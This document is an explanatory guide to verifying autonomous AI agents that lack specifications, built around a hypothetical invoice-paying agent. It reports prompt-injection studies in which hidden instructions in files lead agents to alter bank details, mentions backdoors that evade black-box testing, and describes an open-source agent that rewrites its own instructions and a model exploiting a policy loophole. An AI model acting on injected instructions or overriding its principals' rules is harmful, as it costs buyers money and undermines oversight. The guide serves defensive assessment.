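# Verifying autonomous AI agents that have no formal specification or published evaluation

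## What there is to verify when an agent comes without a specification

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) connected to tools, memory and instructions so that it can take many actions towards a goal without anyone approving each one. Verifying an agent means finding out, from evidence, whether it does what it should. Verification of ordinary software starts from a specification, which is a statement of required and forbidden behaviour precise enough to check against. Many agents have no specification, published test results or outside review. An assessor, a person or body outside the developer who tests or audits the agent, then has to supply much of what the developer left out.

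### An agent that pays invoices

In a hypothetical example, a small vendor sells an agent that reads supplier invoices and pays them. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent picks out the supplier, the amount and the bank account, looks up the purchase order, sends the payment through the bank's interface and enters it in the ledger. The vendor rents the language model from a large AI company and built the harness itself. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the instructions, the email and banking tools, the memory of past invoices, the permissions and the schedule. The buyer gets only two claims in writing, both on the product page: that the agent "handles your payables accurately" and that the underlying model passed its maker's safety tests.

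Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, treats evaluating an agent as evaluating the harness and the model working together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark, adds the environment they operate in. The invoice agent's environment includes the buyer's mailbox, supplier list and bank account. The AI company therefore controls the model, the vendor controls the harness, the buyer controls the environment, and probably none of them has seen the whole system.

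Each run leaves a trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. It also leaves an end state, the condition of the outside systems after the run. For the invoice agent, the end state is the payments that left the bank. Anthropic illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. Its last message may say that a flight is booked, but the evaluator needs to check whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, the invoice agent's last message could report one payment of €1,840 (an invented figure) when the bank made two, because the first request timed out and the agent sent it again.

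Testers also need an oracle, which is a person or program that judges whether a result is correct. It can be an accountant, a second language model with a marking scheme, or a script that compares the bank statement with a list of expected payments.

### Verification, validation and audit

A specification is a list of requirements, each a single statement that can be checked. "Never pay an account that is not on the supplier list" is a requirement. "Handles your payables accurately" is not, because two careful people could review the same month of payments and disagree about whether the agent met it.

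Verification checks whether the agent meets its specification, validation checks whether that specification is the right one, and an audit checks whether the developer's claims are true. People confuse the three, but an agent can easily pass one and fail another.

Suppose the vendor had written one requirement, that the agent pay every invoice matching an open purchase order. An agent could meet this requirement and still pay the same invoice twice if a supplier sends a second copy before anyone has closed the order. It would pass verification but fail validation. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes the same problem in ordinary programs, where a specification may be good enough to verify one implementation but too permissive to exclude unintended behaviour.

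An agent can also fail a test without clearly being at fault. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, because it found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the test allowed for. Running the test again cannot settle whether this was a fault, because that depends on whom the agent works for. The passenger would be pleased, but an airline that had written the policy might not be.

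A vendor might claim that its agent processes 99% of invoices without error (again an invented figure). An auditor could confirm this for the tidy PDFs the vendor tried, but the buyer would still know little about how the agent handles crumpled scans.

The vocabulary is not settled, so anyone reading across the literature has to watch the word "verification". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use it for confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, which is nearer to audit in the sense above. (Their proposal concerns the companies that develop the most capable AI systems. It leaves aside firms that merely integrate other people's systems, and the invoice vendor looks like one of those.)

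Verification checks an agent against a specification, so an assessor who has none must write the requirements first. The assessor is then also responsible for validation, because any mistake in the requirements is the assessor's own. If there is no published evaluation either, an auditor has only the product page to work from.

### Why a safety test of the model does not cover the agent

The vendor's one safety claim is about the model rather than the agent. A test of whether a model refuses to help with weapons has no bearing on whether an agent pays a duplicate invoice. Even for weapons requests, the model may not refuse as reliably when it runs inside an agent's harness.

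*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) tested four GPT models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, first on their own and then inside five scientific agent harnesses, without changing the model weights. In some combinations, the agent complied far more often than the model alone, even when the request was made plainly. In others, compliance fell or barely changed. The newest model's compliance with plain requests barely changed, but under an attack that adapts to the model's earlier answers, it complied more often in every harness than it did alone. Lee and colleagues do not know which parts of a harness cause the shift, and chemistry is very different from accounts payable. Their advice still applies to other agents. They recommend testing the assembled agent, and testing it again whenever the model, the instructions, the tools or the logic connecting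 them change.

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested a risk closer to the one payment agents face. It gave agents harmless tasks in a sealed environment and hid a malicious instruction in one of the files or messages they would handle. Against one model, the attack succeeded several times as often in one harness as in another. Most runs completed the user's task with every combination of model and harness, so a finished task was poor evidence of a safe run. An invoice agent could pay the right supplier the right amount and, in the same run, overwrite another supplier's bank details because of an instruction hidden in the invoice PDF.

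*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a stronger general claim, that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are as chatbots, so prompts, tools and environment need safe design too. "Often" seems right, given the mixed chemistry results. Testing the bare model is still useful, because without that result for comparison, an assessor who finds a weakness cannot tell whether it came from the model or the harness.

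### What a proof can show, and what a test can

Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, needs a specification even more than testing does, so it is not a way round the missing test results. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), defines the problem as follows. Given a task, an agent produces a plan π = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), where each aₖ is an action such as a tool call. A safety property φ is a statement in a formal language. Verifying the plan means determining whether π ⊨ φ, read as "π satisfies φ".

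For the invoice agent φ might be: for every step k, if aₖ is a payment to account x, then x is on the supplier list at step k. A program can go down the plan and check that. Take φ away and there is nothing left to prove, because "the agent is safe" is not a statement that a checker can accept. (Turning an ordinary sentence into φ is hard enough that Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field.)

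A proof also establishes only φ. A plan that pays a listed supplier five times for one delivery satisfies the property above. A proof about one plan applies only to that plan, and the same invoice may lead to a different plan on another run, since a model's output varies.

Testing is limited in a different way because it cannot prove a requirement containing "never", which covers every possible run. A single run in which the agent pays an unlisted account refutes the requirement, even if ten thousand other runs were good, and that run may come next. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said at a 1969 conference in Rome, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs," a remark printed in the NATO Science Committee's *Software Engineering Techniques* (1970).

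A tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* describes this exception. It would cover a lookup table of forty tax codes but not the invoice agent, because nobody can list every invoice a supplier might send. Even a complete list would not be enough, since the agent may handle the same invoice well on one run and badly on the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts will pass three in a row with probability 0.75³, or about 42%. A buyer who watches three demonstrations of such an agent therefore has a fair chance of seeing no failures.

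A counterexample proves a fault only if the requirement is right and the oracle judged the run correctly, as the flight-booking loophole showed. Some requirements also set a rate, such as no more than one wrong payment in a thousand, so a single wrong payment does not show that the agent violates them. A clean record, meaning a set of test runs in which nobody saw a failure, does not prove that the agent meets such a requirement, but with enough runs it can show that the failure rate is probably below a certain level.

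### What developers disclose

Nobody seems to have counted how many small vendors leave their buyers in this position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a count for prominent products, recording what was public about 30 agents on 31 December 2025.

The selection began with 95 candidate agents, found with the help of language models. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue broad goals through at least three tool calls of its own, have write access to a computer and handle loosely worded tasks. It also needed one sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least a billion dollars. Finally, it had to be a public, general-purpose product that works off the shelf. The final 30 were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise workflow agents.

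Seven authors then coded each of the 30 agents on 45 fields, producing 1,350 entries. Each person coded one set of fields for all the agents to keep the coding consistent, and at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. They worked from public documents and ran no tests. Developers had four weeks to send corrections but sent substantive comments on only 4 of the agents.

Staufer and colleagues found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Four had a system card, a formal document on safety and evaluation, about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, only these four of the 13 most autonomous agents had any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent. Enterprise agents, the category closest to the invoice agent, had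 the largest share of empty safety entries, 69 out of 104. Their makers tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and data security. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer said that it is common to "tick the AI safety box" with the language model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent built on it. The invoice vendor's product page also relies on the language model's safety and discloses little or nothing about the agent's.

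All of these figures count disclosures. The annotators wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and reserved "None" for confirmed absence, so the makers of some of those 25 agents may have done extensive internal testing that they never published. Outsiders can draw no assurance from tests they can't see, but they can ask for them, and a vendor that has done the testing should be able to answer quickly.

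The invoice agent would not have qualified for the Index, which excludes agents built for a single domain and favours large developers. Within the sample, the big AI companies reported most fully on safety. That gives some reason to expect less from a small vendor, although Staufer and colleagues warn only that smaller agents may show different patterns. The data are also ageing, as the AI Agent Index website still carried the 2025 edition, with the same 30 agents, in late August 2026.

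### The order of the work

An assessor in the invoice buyer's position first establishes which agent is on offer and how much of it the vendor will let them inspect. The assessor then writes the requirements, because a run cannot pass or fail without one. The next steps are to collect records that nobody could have altered without detection, work out from the traces how the agent behaves, and build a test environment. The assessor then decides how to judge results when nobody knows the correct answer, and runs the tests often enough to support a conclusion. After that, people try to make the agent fail. Finally, the assessor grades how independent the audit was and decides whether to deploy the agent and within what limits.

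## Identify the agent and secure access to it

Two customers of the same vendor may be running different agents. One may have older instructions, broader bank permissions or six months of invoices in memory, and any of these can affect what the agent pays. Before running any test, an assessor therefore completes an inventory, a dated list of everything that makes up the agent. The vendor can draft it, but the assessor then checks each entry against a record the vendor doesn't control or against what the agent does.

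| Entry | What to write down | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The dated identifier, the settings and any substitute model | Read the AI company's usage records |
| Instructions | The full text, including anything the harness adds during a run | Read a logged copy of the complete request to the model |
| Tools | Every function the agent can call and the service behind it | Compare with the access logs of the mailbox, bank and ledger |
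| Credentials | Each account, key or token and what it permits | Open the permissions page of the system that issued it |
| Memory | What the agent stores, where, and who can add to it | Plant a harmless marker in one invoice and look for it in later runs |
| Schedules | Every timer or event that wakes the agent | Watch for logins during a week without invoices |
| Who can instruct it | Every person, address or file whose text can direct the agent | Send harmless requests from addresses that should have no authority |
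| Self-modification | Any instruction, memory, tool or schedule that the agent can alter | Check write permissions and compare the files before and after a run |

For the invoice agent, credentials are the easiest entry to check because the buyer issued them. Suppose the vendor's draft says that the agent "reads" the mailbox, but the buyer's email administrator checks the permissions page and finds that the agent's token also lets it send and delete messages. Without running a test, the buyer has learned that the agent could email a supplier or delete the only copy of an invoice it had misread.

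Some of the other checks are weaker. A week without activity rules out a daily task but not a month-end one. If the planted marker turns up in a later run, the agent carries memory between runs, but its absence doesn't rule out memory, because the agent may have stored the marker and had no reason to use it. The AI company's service usually returns a model name with each response, but the response passes through the vendor's harness, which could alter the name. The buyer can avoid this by opening its own account with the AI company and having the harness use that account, so that the usage records come straight to the buyer.

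### Why OpenClaw is hard to pin down

An inventory can be difficult even when nothing is secret. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and direct through chat apps (it underlies the agents that researchers attacked in the *Agents of Chaos* study). Anyone can read its code, but much of what a given installation will do depends on more than the code.

OpenClaw keeps its instructions and long-term memory in ordinary text files. The agent adds notes to these files as it works and can rewrite the instructions it will follow next time. A copy that an assessor made on Monday may therefore be out of date by Friday, even if nobody has released an update.

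The agent also acts without being asked. By default, a timer wakes it every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. An assessor who tested it only by sending messages would miss this activity. The checklist it reads when it wakes is another file it can edit, so it can give itself future tasks.

"OpenClaw" names only the harness, and the user chooses the model. Someone else's good results with one model are therefore weak evidence about an installation that uses another. A useful inventory describes the specific installation, including its files, timer settings and model, as of a stated date.

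### Freezing a version

To freeze a version, the assessor copies every file in the harness and computes a hash of each one, a short string that changes if even one character of the file changes. The assessor and the vendor each keep a signed copy of the list of hashes. Nobody outside the AI company can hash a rented model, so the list gives the model's dated identifier instead. A general product name isn't enough, because the AI company can reassign it to a newer model without telling anyone.

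The assessor also needs to restore the same starting memory before each run. Otherwise, the agent will process the fortieth test invoice with memories of the first thirty-nine.

If the agent rewrites some of its own files, an assessor can make them read-only during the tests, but the results then apply only to an agent that cannot change its own instructions or remember anything new. That is fine if the buyer will also deploy it with the files locked. If the buyer wants the agent to learn, the assessor should test it from several saved states, including one with months of accumulated notes, and treat the agent as a new version after any later change to its instruction files.

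After deployment, the assessor can hash the files again and compare. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, however, the vendor supplies the hashes, so the buyer needs its own evidence. For example, the assessor can rerun a small set of test invoices that the vendor has never seen. Because the agent's output varies, the assessor has to compare frequencies rather than single answers. Suppose the agent held back a doubtful invoice for human review in 18 of 20 runs during testing, but in 9 of 20 after deployment (invented figures). If nothing had changed, a gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 6 times in 1,000, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small sets of counts. Something has probably changed, although the test doesn't identify what. Matching results are less informative, because an altered agent may still handle those invoices the same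 way.

The same approach works for models. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the outputs of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with outputs from the weights Meta published. Eleven endpoints differed by more than chance would explain.

The largest AI companies also have this problem. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the version evaluators test is too different from the one the public gets. They also want evaluators to keep access to the tested version after an update replaces it, so that others can repeat the work. An invoice vendor can keep an old harness working only as long as the AI company keeps serving the old model.

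### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

How much an assessor can conclude depends on the access level, meaning how much of the agent and its documentation the vendor lets them see and use. Charnock and colleagues describe three depths of access to a model.

With black-box access, the assessor sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Like any testing, this can reveal faults but gives only weak evidence that there are none. Black-box methods have proved especially unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). This level of access requires the least from the developer, mainly staff time and some usage.

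Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. The assessor might see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, or train the model further on their own data. Log-probabilities allow more precise estimates from fewer runs, and further training can bring out behaviour that ordinary questions miss. This access is riskier for the developer because an outsider can use log-probabilities to work out details of the model's size and design.

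White-box access lets an assessor inspect everything, including the model's internal calculations. It supports the most confident conclusions, because the assessor can look for a capability or hidden behaviour without waiting for the right input to trigger it. It also gives an outsider the best chance of reconstructing parts of the model. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the model on their own servers or having the assessor work on site. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no external evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

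The paper combines these depths of access with two other things an assessor needs, information and time. Its lowest overall level pairs black-box access with limited information and at least 20 business days, the period that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. Actual periods have been much shorter; external evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More access, information or time doesn't make up for a lack of the others. A full description of the training data won't reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods can find, and an assessor with three days can't make much use of extensive documentation.

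All of this concerns models, but the invoice vendor rents its model and can't give anyone white-box access to it. It can give white-box access to the harness, which is probably worth more to the buyer. Suppose the vendor says that the agent never pays the same invoice twice. Black-box tests can show only that it didn't pay twice in the runs tested. With the source code, the assessor can see whether the rule is only an instruction, which the model may ignore, or whether a program compares every payment with earlier ones before the money leaves, a check the model can't skip.

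The inventory is also a modest request by the standards of large AI companies. Charnock and colleagues' scale rates disclosure of the main instructions, tools and permissions as minimal. The next level adds non-public details of tool and data connections, and only disclosure of the harness's full architecture is comprehensive. A vendor worried about leaks can offer a temporary account or show the code on its own machine. It can also ask how the assessor handles confidential information. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, sorts what it learns into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation.

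A vendor that won't share its own test results may still answer yes or no when asked whether any of them contradict the assessor's findings. OpenAI gave METR this kind of assurance. The answer is still only the vendor's word, but having it in writing gives the buyer something to rely on in a dispute.

### What assessors ask of large developers and what a buyer can get

Assessors ask much more of the largest developers, whose models raise more serious concerns. METR, for instance, has proposed a way to keep the public better informed about loss of control, when people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Charnock and colleagues include model checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) in even the lowest of their overall access levels, and the highest adds full transcripts of the developer's internal tests. They also warn that query limits may keep evaluators from getting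 statistically significant results.

A company may use a model internally long before selling it, so there is a case for examining earlier checkpoints as well as the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that an outsider can't see by querying the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place where the company uses the model.

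Large developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access, though unevenly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) judged that the agreements fell short of the OpenAI chief executive's promise of employee-level access.

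Deep access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Readers of a buyer's report would need to know the same things, so the same right is worth asking for even when the vendor insists on secrecy.

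The invoice buyer will get no checkpoints, because the vendor has none. Older versions of the harness are the nearest substitute, and they help show when a fault first appeared. The buyer may have more success getting transcripts. The vendor has good reason to keep other customers' traces private, but much less reason to withhold traces of the buyer's own invoices. The number of test runs depends mostly on money. If the model costs €0.04 per invoice, 5,000 test runs cost €200 (invented figures), which the buyer can offer to pay.

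The buyer also controls the mailbox, the supplier list and the bank account, so it can see end states without asking the vendor. And it can decline to buy. If the vendor refuses to complete the inventory, the buyer has less evidence, but the refusal doesn't prove that the agent is faulty, since a firm of five people may never have written this information down.

### What an assessor may do without consent

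An assessor needs no permission from the vendor to read public documents or, if the buyer agrees, to study the logs of the buyer's mailbox and bank. They also need none to run an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own machine, although the rented model behind it has its own terms. It is less clear whether they may send strange invoices through the buyer's account, because terms of service often forbid reverse engineering or trying to bypass safeguards. A vendor can respond to a breach by closing the account or suing.

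European Union law limits what such terms can forbid. Under Article 5(3) of the Software Directive (2009/24/EC), someone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it in the ways they are allowed to. Article 8 voids contrary contract terms. This helps a buyer who installs the agent, but it probably does little for one who uses it through the vendor's website, because that buyer has no copy.

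Criminal law mainly concerns whether the person had authority to enter the system. The EU's Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access without right when the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is broader because the offence doesn't require getting past a security measure. Parliament passed it without a defence for good-faith research, though ministers said in 2025 that they were looking at adding one.

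The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they merely use permitted access for an improper purpose. The Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. On this reading, testing inside the buyer's own account carries a fairly low risk of federal prosecution, but the risk is much higher if a test reaches another customer's invoices.

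Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to find or fix a security flaw and designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing. It also may not cover research into every kind of agent failure. For example, paying a duplicate invoice is a fault but perhaps not a security flaw.

Safe harbours, which are promises not to punish people who test within stated rules, are meant to fill such gaps. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It binds only the organisations that adopt it, and only for systems they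 own or control. If the invoice vendor adopted it, the assessor would still have no promise from the AI company or the bank.

A buyer can get firmer protection by writing permission into the contract before signing. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, written for the largest developers by a research organisation that studies AI governance, lists seven matters to settle: scope, information gathering, duration, timing, terms of engagement, disclosure and escalation. For the invoice agent, most of them fit on a page or two:

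- The vendor permits a named assessor to test named accounts between stated dates, and lists any forbidden methods.
- It supplies a test copy that cannot move real money, together with the full traces of the buyer's runs.
- It confirms that its agreement with the AI company allows the tests, or obtains permission.
- It completes the inventory and gives notice, say 30 days, before changing the model, instructions, tools or permissions.
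- The buyer may share the results with its auditors and insurers, and may say what the vendor withheld.
- If the vendor changes the agent without notice, the buyer may suspend it, return to the previous version or end the contract without penalty.

A small vendor may find the notice period the hardest term to honour, because the AI company can retire a model on its own timetable. The contract can therefore require the vendor to pass on any retirement notice at once and to keep the replacement model away from real payments until the assessor has tested it.

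## Write the requirements the developer did not write

When the developer has written no requirements, the assessor can draw them from the vendor's claims, the buyer's rules for its own staff, the law, and an analysis of the harm the agent could do with each tool it can use.

### Where requirements come from

Marketing claims offer the least detail, but the vendor can't easily disown them. If a vendor claims that its invoice agent "handles your payables accurately", the assessor can ask in writing whether that covers the amount, the account and the date, and whether a duplicate payment counts as an error. Each clear answer becomes a requirement. Marketing claims rarely cover what an agent must never do, so the assessor usually has to find the prohibitions elsewhere.

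The buyer's payment manual is more useful. It may require a manager to approve large payments, or bar anyone who edits the supplier list from also sending payments. But people write these manuals for human clerks, and leave out what clerks don't need to be told. If a line in an invoice told a clerk to change another supplier's bank details, she would probably ask someone first, while an agent might make the change without asking.

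Legal requirements apply whether or not anyone has written them down for the agent. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) stress that these requirements differ by product, sector and jurisdiction. For a European invoice buyer, sanctions law forbids payments to listed people and companies, late-payment law entitles suppliers to interest, and tax law requires the company to keep its invoices. The buyer can't pass these duties to the agent. The paper cites a 2024 case that held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's false statements.

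The assessor uses harm analysis to look for dangers missing from the other sources. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety method used in aviation. The assessor lists everyone the agent can affect, notes what each of them values, and treats the opposite of each value as a possible loss. The assessor then works out what the agent could do to cause each loss and writes requirements to prevent the losses that matter.

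Doshi and colleagues give the example of an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to the user's coworkers. Nobody attacked the agent, and each tool worked as intended. The user values privacy, so the requirement is that such emails contain only essential details of the event. Doshi and colleagues checked their approach on a formal model rather than a working agent, so they have shown that it can produce enforceable rules, but not that it finds every hazard.

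STPA also sorts unsafe actions into four types, which an assessor can check for in each tool in the inventory. With the payment tool, the invoice agent could send a payment it shouldn't, fail to send one it should, pay before a manager approves, or carry on too long by repeating a payment after a timeout.

A language model can help with this analysis, but somebody should check its work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools, and one hazard it finds is a tampered system description that steers the analysis. The invoice vendor's description of its tools could also steer the analysis, even if the vendor meant no harm.

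### When the sources conflict

The law comes first because no contract or company rule can permit what the law forbids. If a supplier is on a sanctions list, the agent must not pay it, even if its invoice is valid and overdue. The buyer's rules come before the vendor's claims because the buyer's money is at stake. If the vendor promises payment within minutes but the buyer wants a manager to review large invoices, the agent should wait for that review before paying them.

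Disagreements within the buyer's company are harder to resolve. The purchasing team may want to pay suppliers early to keep their goodwill, while the finance team wants to keep the cash until the due date. The assessor has no authority to choose between them but can ask whoever is responsible for the budget and record the answer with a name and date. Until someone decides, the agent should stop and ask.

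Some requirements conflict only when a person fails to respond. Suppose the agent must never pay a large invoice without approval and must pay every valid invoice by its due date. It can meet both requirements if the manager approves in time, so a program that checks for logical contradictions will find none. If the manager is on holiday, the agent has to break one of the requirements. The assessor can catch such cases by asking what happens when each person or system doesn't answer. Here the solution is to let the agent meet the deadline by either paying the invoice or passing it to another person.

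### The invoice agent's requirements

Someone can check a vague aim once they can name the record that would show a breach. For an agent with tools, requirements usually take one of five forms: a forbidden action, a required order of actions, a limit on an amount, a required end state, or a condition under which the agent must stop and ask. The list below ranks eight requirements for the invoice agent by how severe a breach would be, with the most severe first. The amounts are invented.

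| Rank | Requirement | Form | Main source | Likely loss from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never add or change a bank account on the supplier list | Forbidden action | Payment manual | Later payments go to a thief |
| 2 | Never pay an account that is not on the supplier list | Forbidden action | Harm analysis | Money that the buyer may never recover |
| 3 | Never pay an invoice above €5,000 before a named manager approves it | Required order | Payment manual | One large wrong payment |
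| 4 | Never pay out more than €40,000 in a day | Limit on an amount | Harm analysis | A repeated fault drains the account |
| 5 | The bank shows at most one payment for each invoice | End state | Vendor's claim of accuracy | Money that an honest supplier will return |
| 6 | Hold an invoice and ask a person if its supplier, amount or bank account does not match the buyer's records | Stop and ask | Payment manual | A wrong amount or a missed sign of fraud |
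| 7 | The original of every invoice is still in the mailbox after the run | End state | Tax law | Missing evidence in a tax inspection or dispute |
| 8 | By the due date, the agent has paid each valid invoice or passed it to a person | End state with a deadline | Late-payment law | Interest and an annoyed supplier |

The ranking depends on how much the buyer could lose and how easily it could recover the money. Requirement 1 comes first because an agent that breaks it could add a thief's account to the supplier list and then pay that account while still meeting requirement 2.

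An agent that did nothing would meet the first five requirements, so the list also needs something the agent must do. *Logic Mining from Process Logs* (2025) argues that every set of formal rules should include both safety properties, which forbid something, and liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually. In its example of a compensation process, every registered request must eventually lead to either a rejection or a payment, but not both.

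Requirement 6 needs narrow conditions. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation get used to them and stop paying attention. If the agent asks about every one-cent rounding difference, the accounts team may soon approve whatever it sends.

For the lower-ranked requirements, the buyer may accept a failure rate, such as one late invoice in 200 (an invented figure). The requirement must then state which mix of invoices the rate applies to. In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while one with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. Wiesbrock suggests that a customer's description of the operating conditions, including how often each occurs, can serve as a requirements document. To write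 such a description, the invoice buyer could count how many of last year's invoices were tidy PDFs, poor scans or in a foreign currency.

Requirements are easier to write for an agent with one job. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to such agents because the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements hard to write.

### One requirement in temporal logic

A computer needs an exact meaning for words such as "before" and "until". Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for rules about sequences of events, supplies one. For a single invoice, requirement 3 becomes:

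□(large → (¬pay W approved))

The three words stand for facts that are true or false at each step of a trace:

- **large**: an invoice above €5,000 arrives.
- **pay**: the agent sends a payment for that invoice.
- **approved**: the named manager approves that invoice.

The symbols connect them:

- **□** means "at every step".
- **→** means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true".
- **¬** means "not".
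- **W**, or "weak until", means that the left side must stay true until the right side becomes true, or for good if that never happens.

The agent doesn't pay a large invoice until the manager approves it, and if the manager never approves it, the agent never pays it.

LTL also has a stronger operator, U, which requires the approval to come eventually. With U instead of W, a run would break the rule if the manager rightly refused a fraudulent invoice, even though the agent never paid it. The English word "until" can mean either operator. Alamdari and colleagues' test rules include "a fox should not appear until a circle appears". They formalise it with U, and their more precise English version adds that the circle must eventually appear.

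### Checking traces against the rules

Alamdari and colleagues built TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), a family of algorithms that check an agent's behaviour against LTL rules without access to its internals. The algorithms can audit old logs or monitor an agent as it works.

TRAC uses a labeller and a monitor. The labeller, which can be a language model or ordinary code, decides which facts are true at each step. The monitor then works out what must hold in the rest of the trace to satisfy the rule. When a large invoice arrives, the monitor adds "¬pay W approved" to the conditions it is tracking. If the agent pays next, the condition becomes false, and the monitor reports a violation and the steps that led to it. If the manager approves first, the condition is met and the monitor drops it.

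At each step, the verdict on a requirement is "satisfied", "violated" or neither yet. Requirement 3 can't be judged "satisfied" while the agent is still running, because the agent might break the rule on a later invoice. A rule that the agent must eventually pay every valid invoice can't be judged "violated", because the agent might still pay an outstanding invoice later. Requirement 8 therefore has a deadline.

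The researchers tested TRAC on logs from language-model agents in simulated truck deliveries, cooking and simple science experiments. They compared it with language models that searched the same logs for violations on their own. TRAC achieved the highest F1 scores, a measure that penalises both missed violations and false alarms. Even with a small model labelling the events, it scored higher than the largest models judging alone. Giving those judges perfect labels didn't reliably help, which suggests that their difficulty was in following the order of events rather than recognising them.

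The comparison may favour TRAC somewhat, because the correct answers came from TRAC's own output with perfect labels. A judge that interpreted an English rule differently from the LTL version could therefore lose marks. But a separate experiment with invented events, which didn't involve TRAC, also found that models lose track of events over time. Smaller models started to become less accurate when two related events were about ten steps apart, and their accuracy fell almost to chance as the gap grew. The strongest models handled gaps of up to 1,000 steps under a simple rule but became less accurate under a complex one. Newer models may do better, though ordinary code can already track events without this problem.

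TRAC still depends on its labels. Alamdari and colleagues prove that its "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect, but the language models labelled 87–99% of facts correctly in two settings and only 77–79% in the third, the truck setting. The invoice assessor can avoid most of these errors by reading payments from the bank's records and approvals from the approval system, instead of having a model interpret the trace.

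Another version of TRAC predicts violations a few steps ahead and intervenes. For every model in every setting, at least one type of intervention reduced violations without significantly reducing task performance.

### When the formula has the wrong meaning

A monitor can apply a formula perfectly and still give the wrong answer if the formula doesn't express what the buyer meant. This is a particular risk when a language model translates the requirements. Dantas and colleagues surveyed 38 studies and found that leading models write well-formed LTL more than 90% of the time but often get the meaning wrong. In one study, 44.4% of translations were correct, rising to 86.11% when the system worked with a user to resolve ambiguities.

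The gap was larger for PDDL, a language for describing planning problems. On one benchmark, GPT-4o produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its output had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of these figures as very low because they come from a single benchmark, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Newer models may be better at translating requirements into temporal logic. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then judged the 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for a partly automated process, which still needs a person to check the result.

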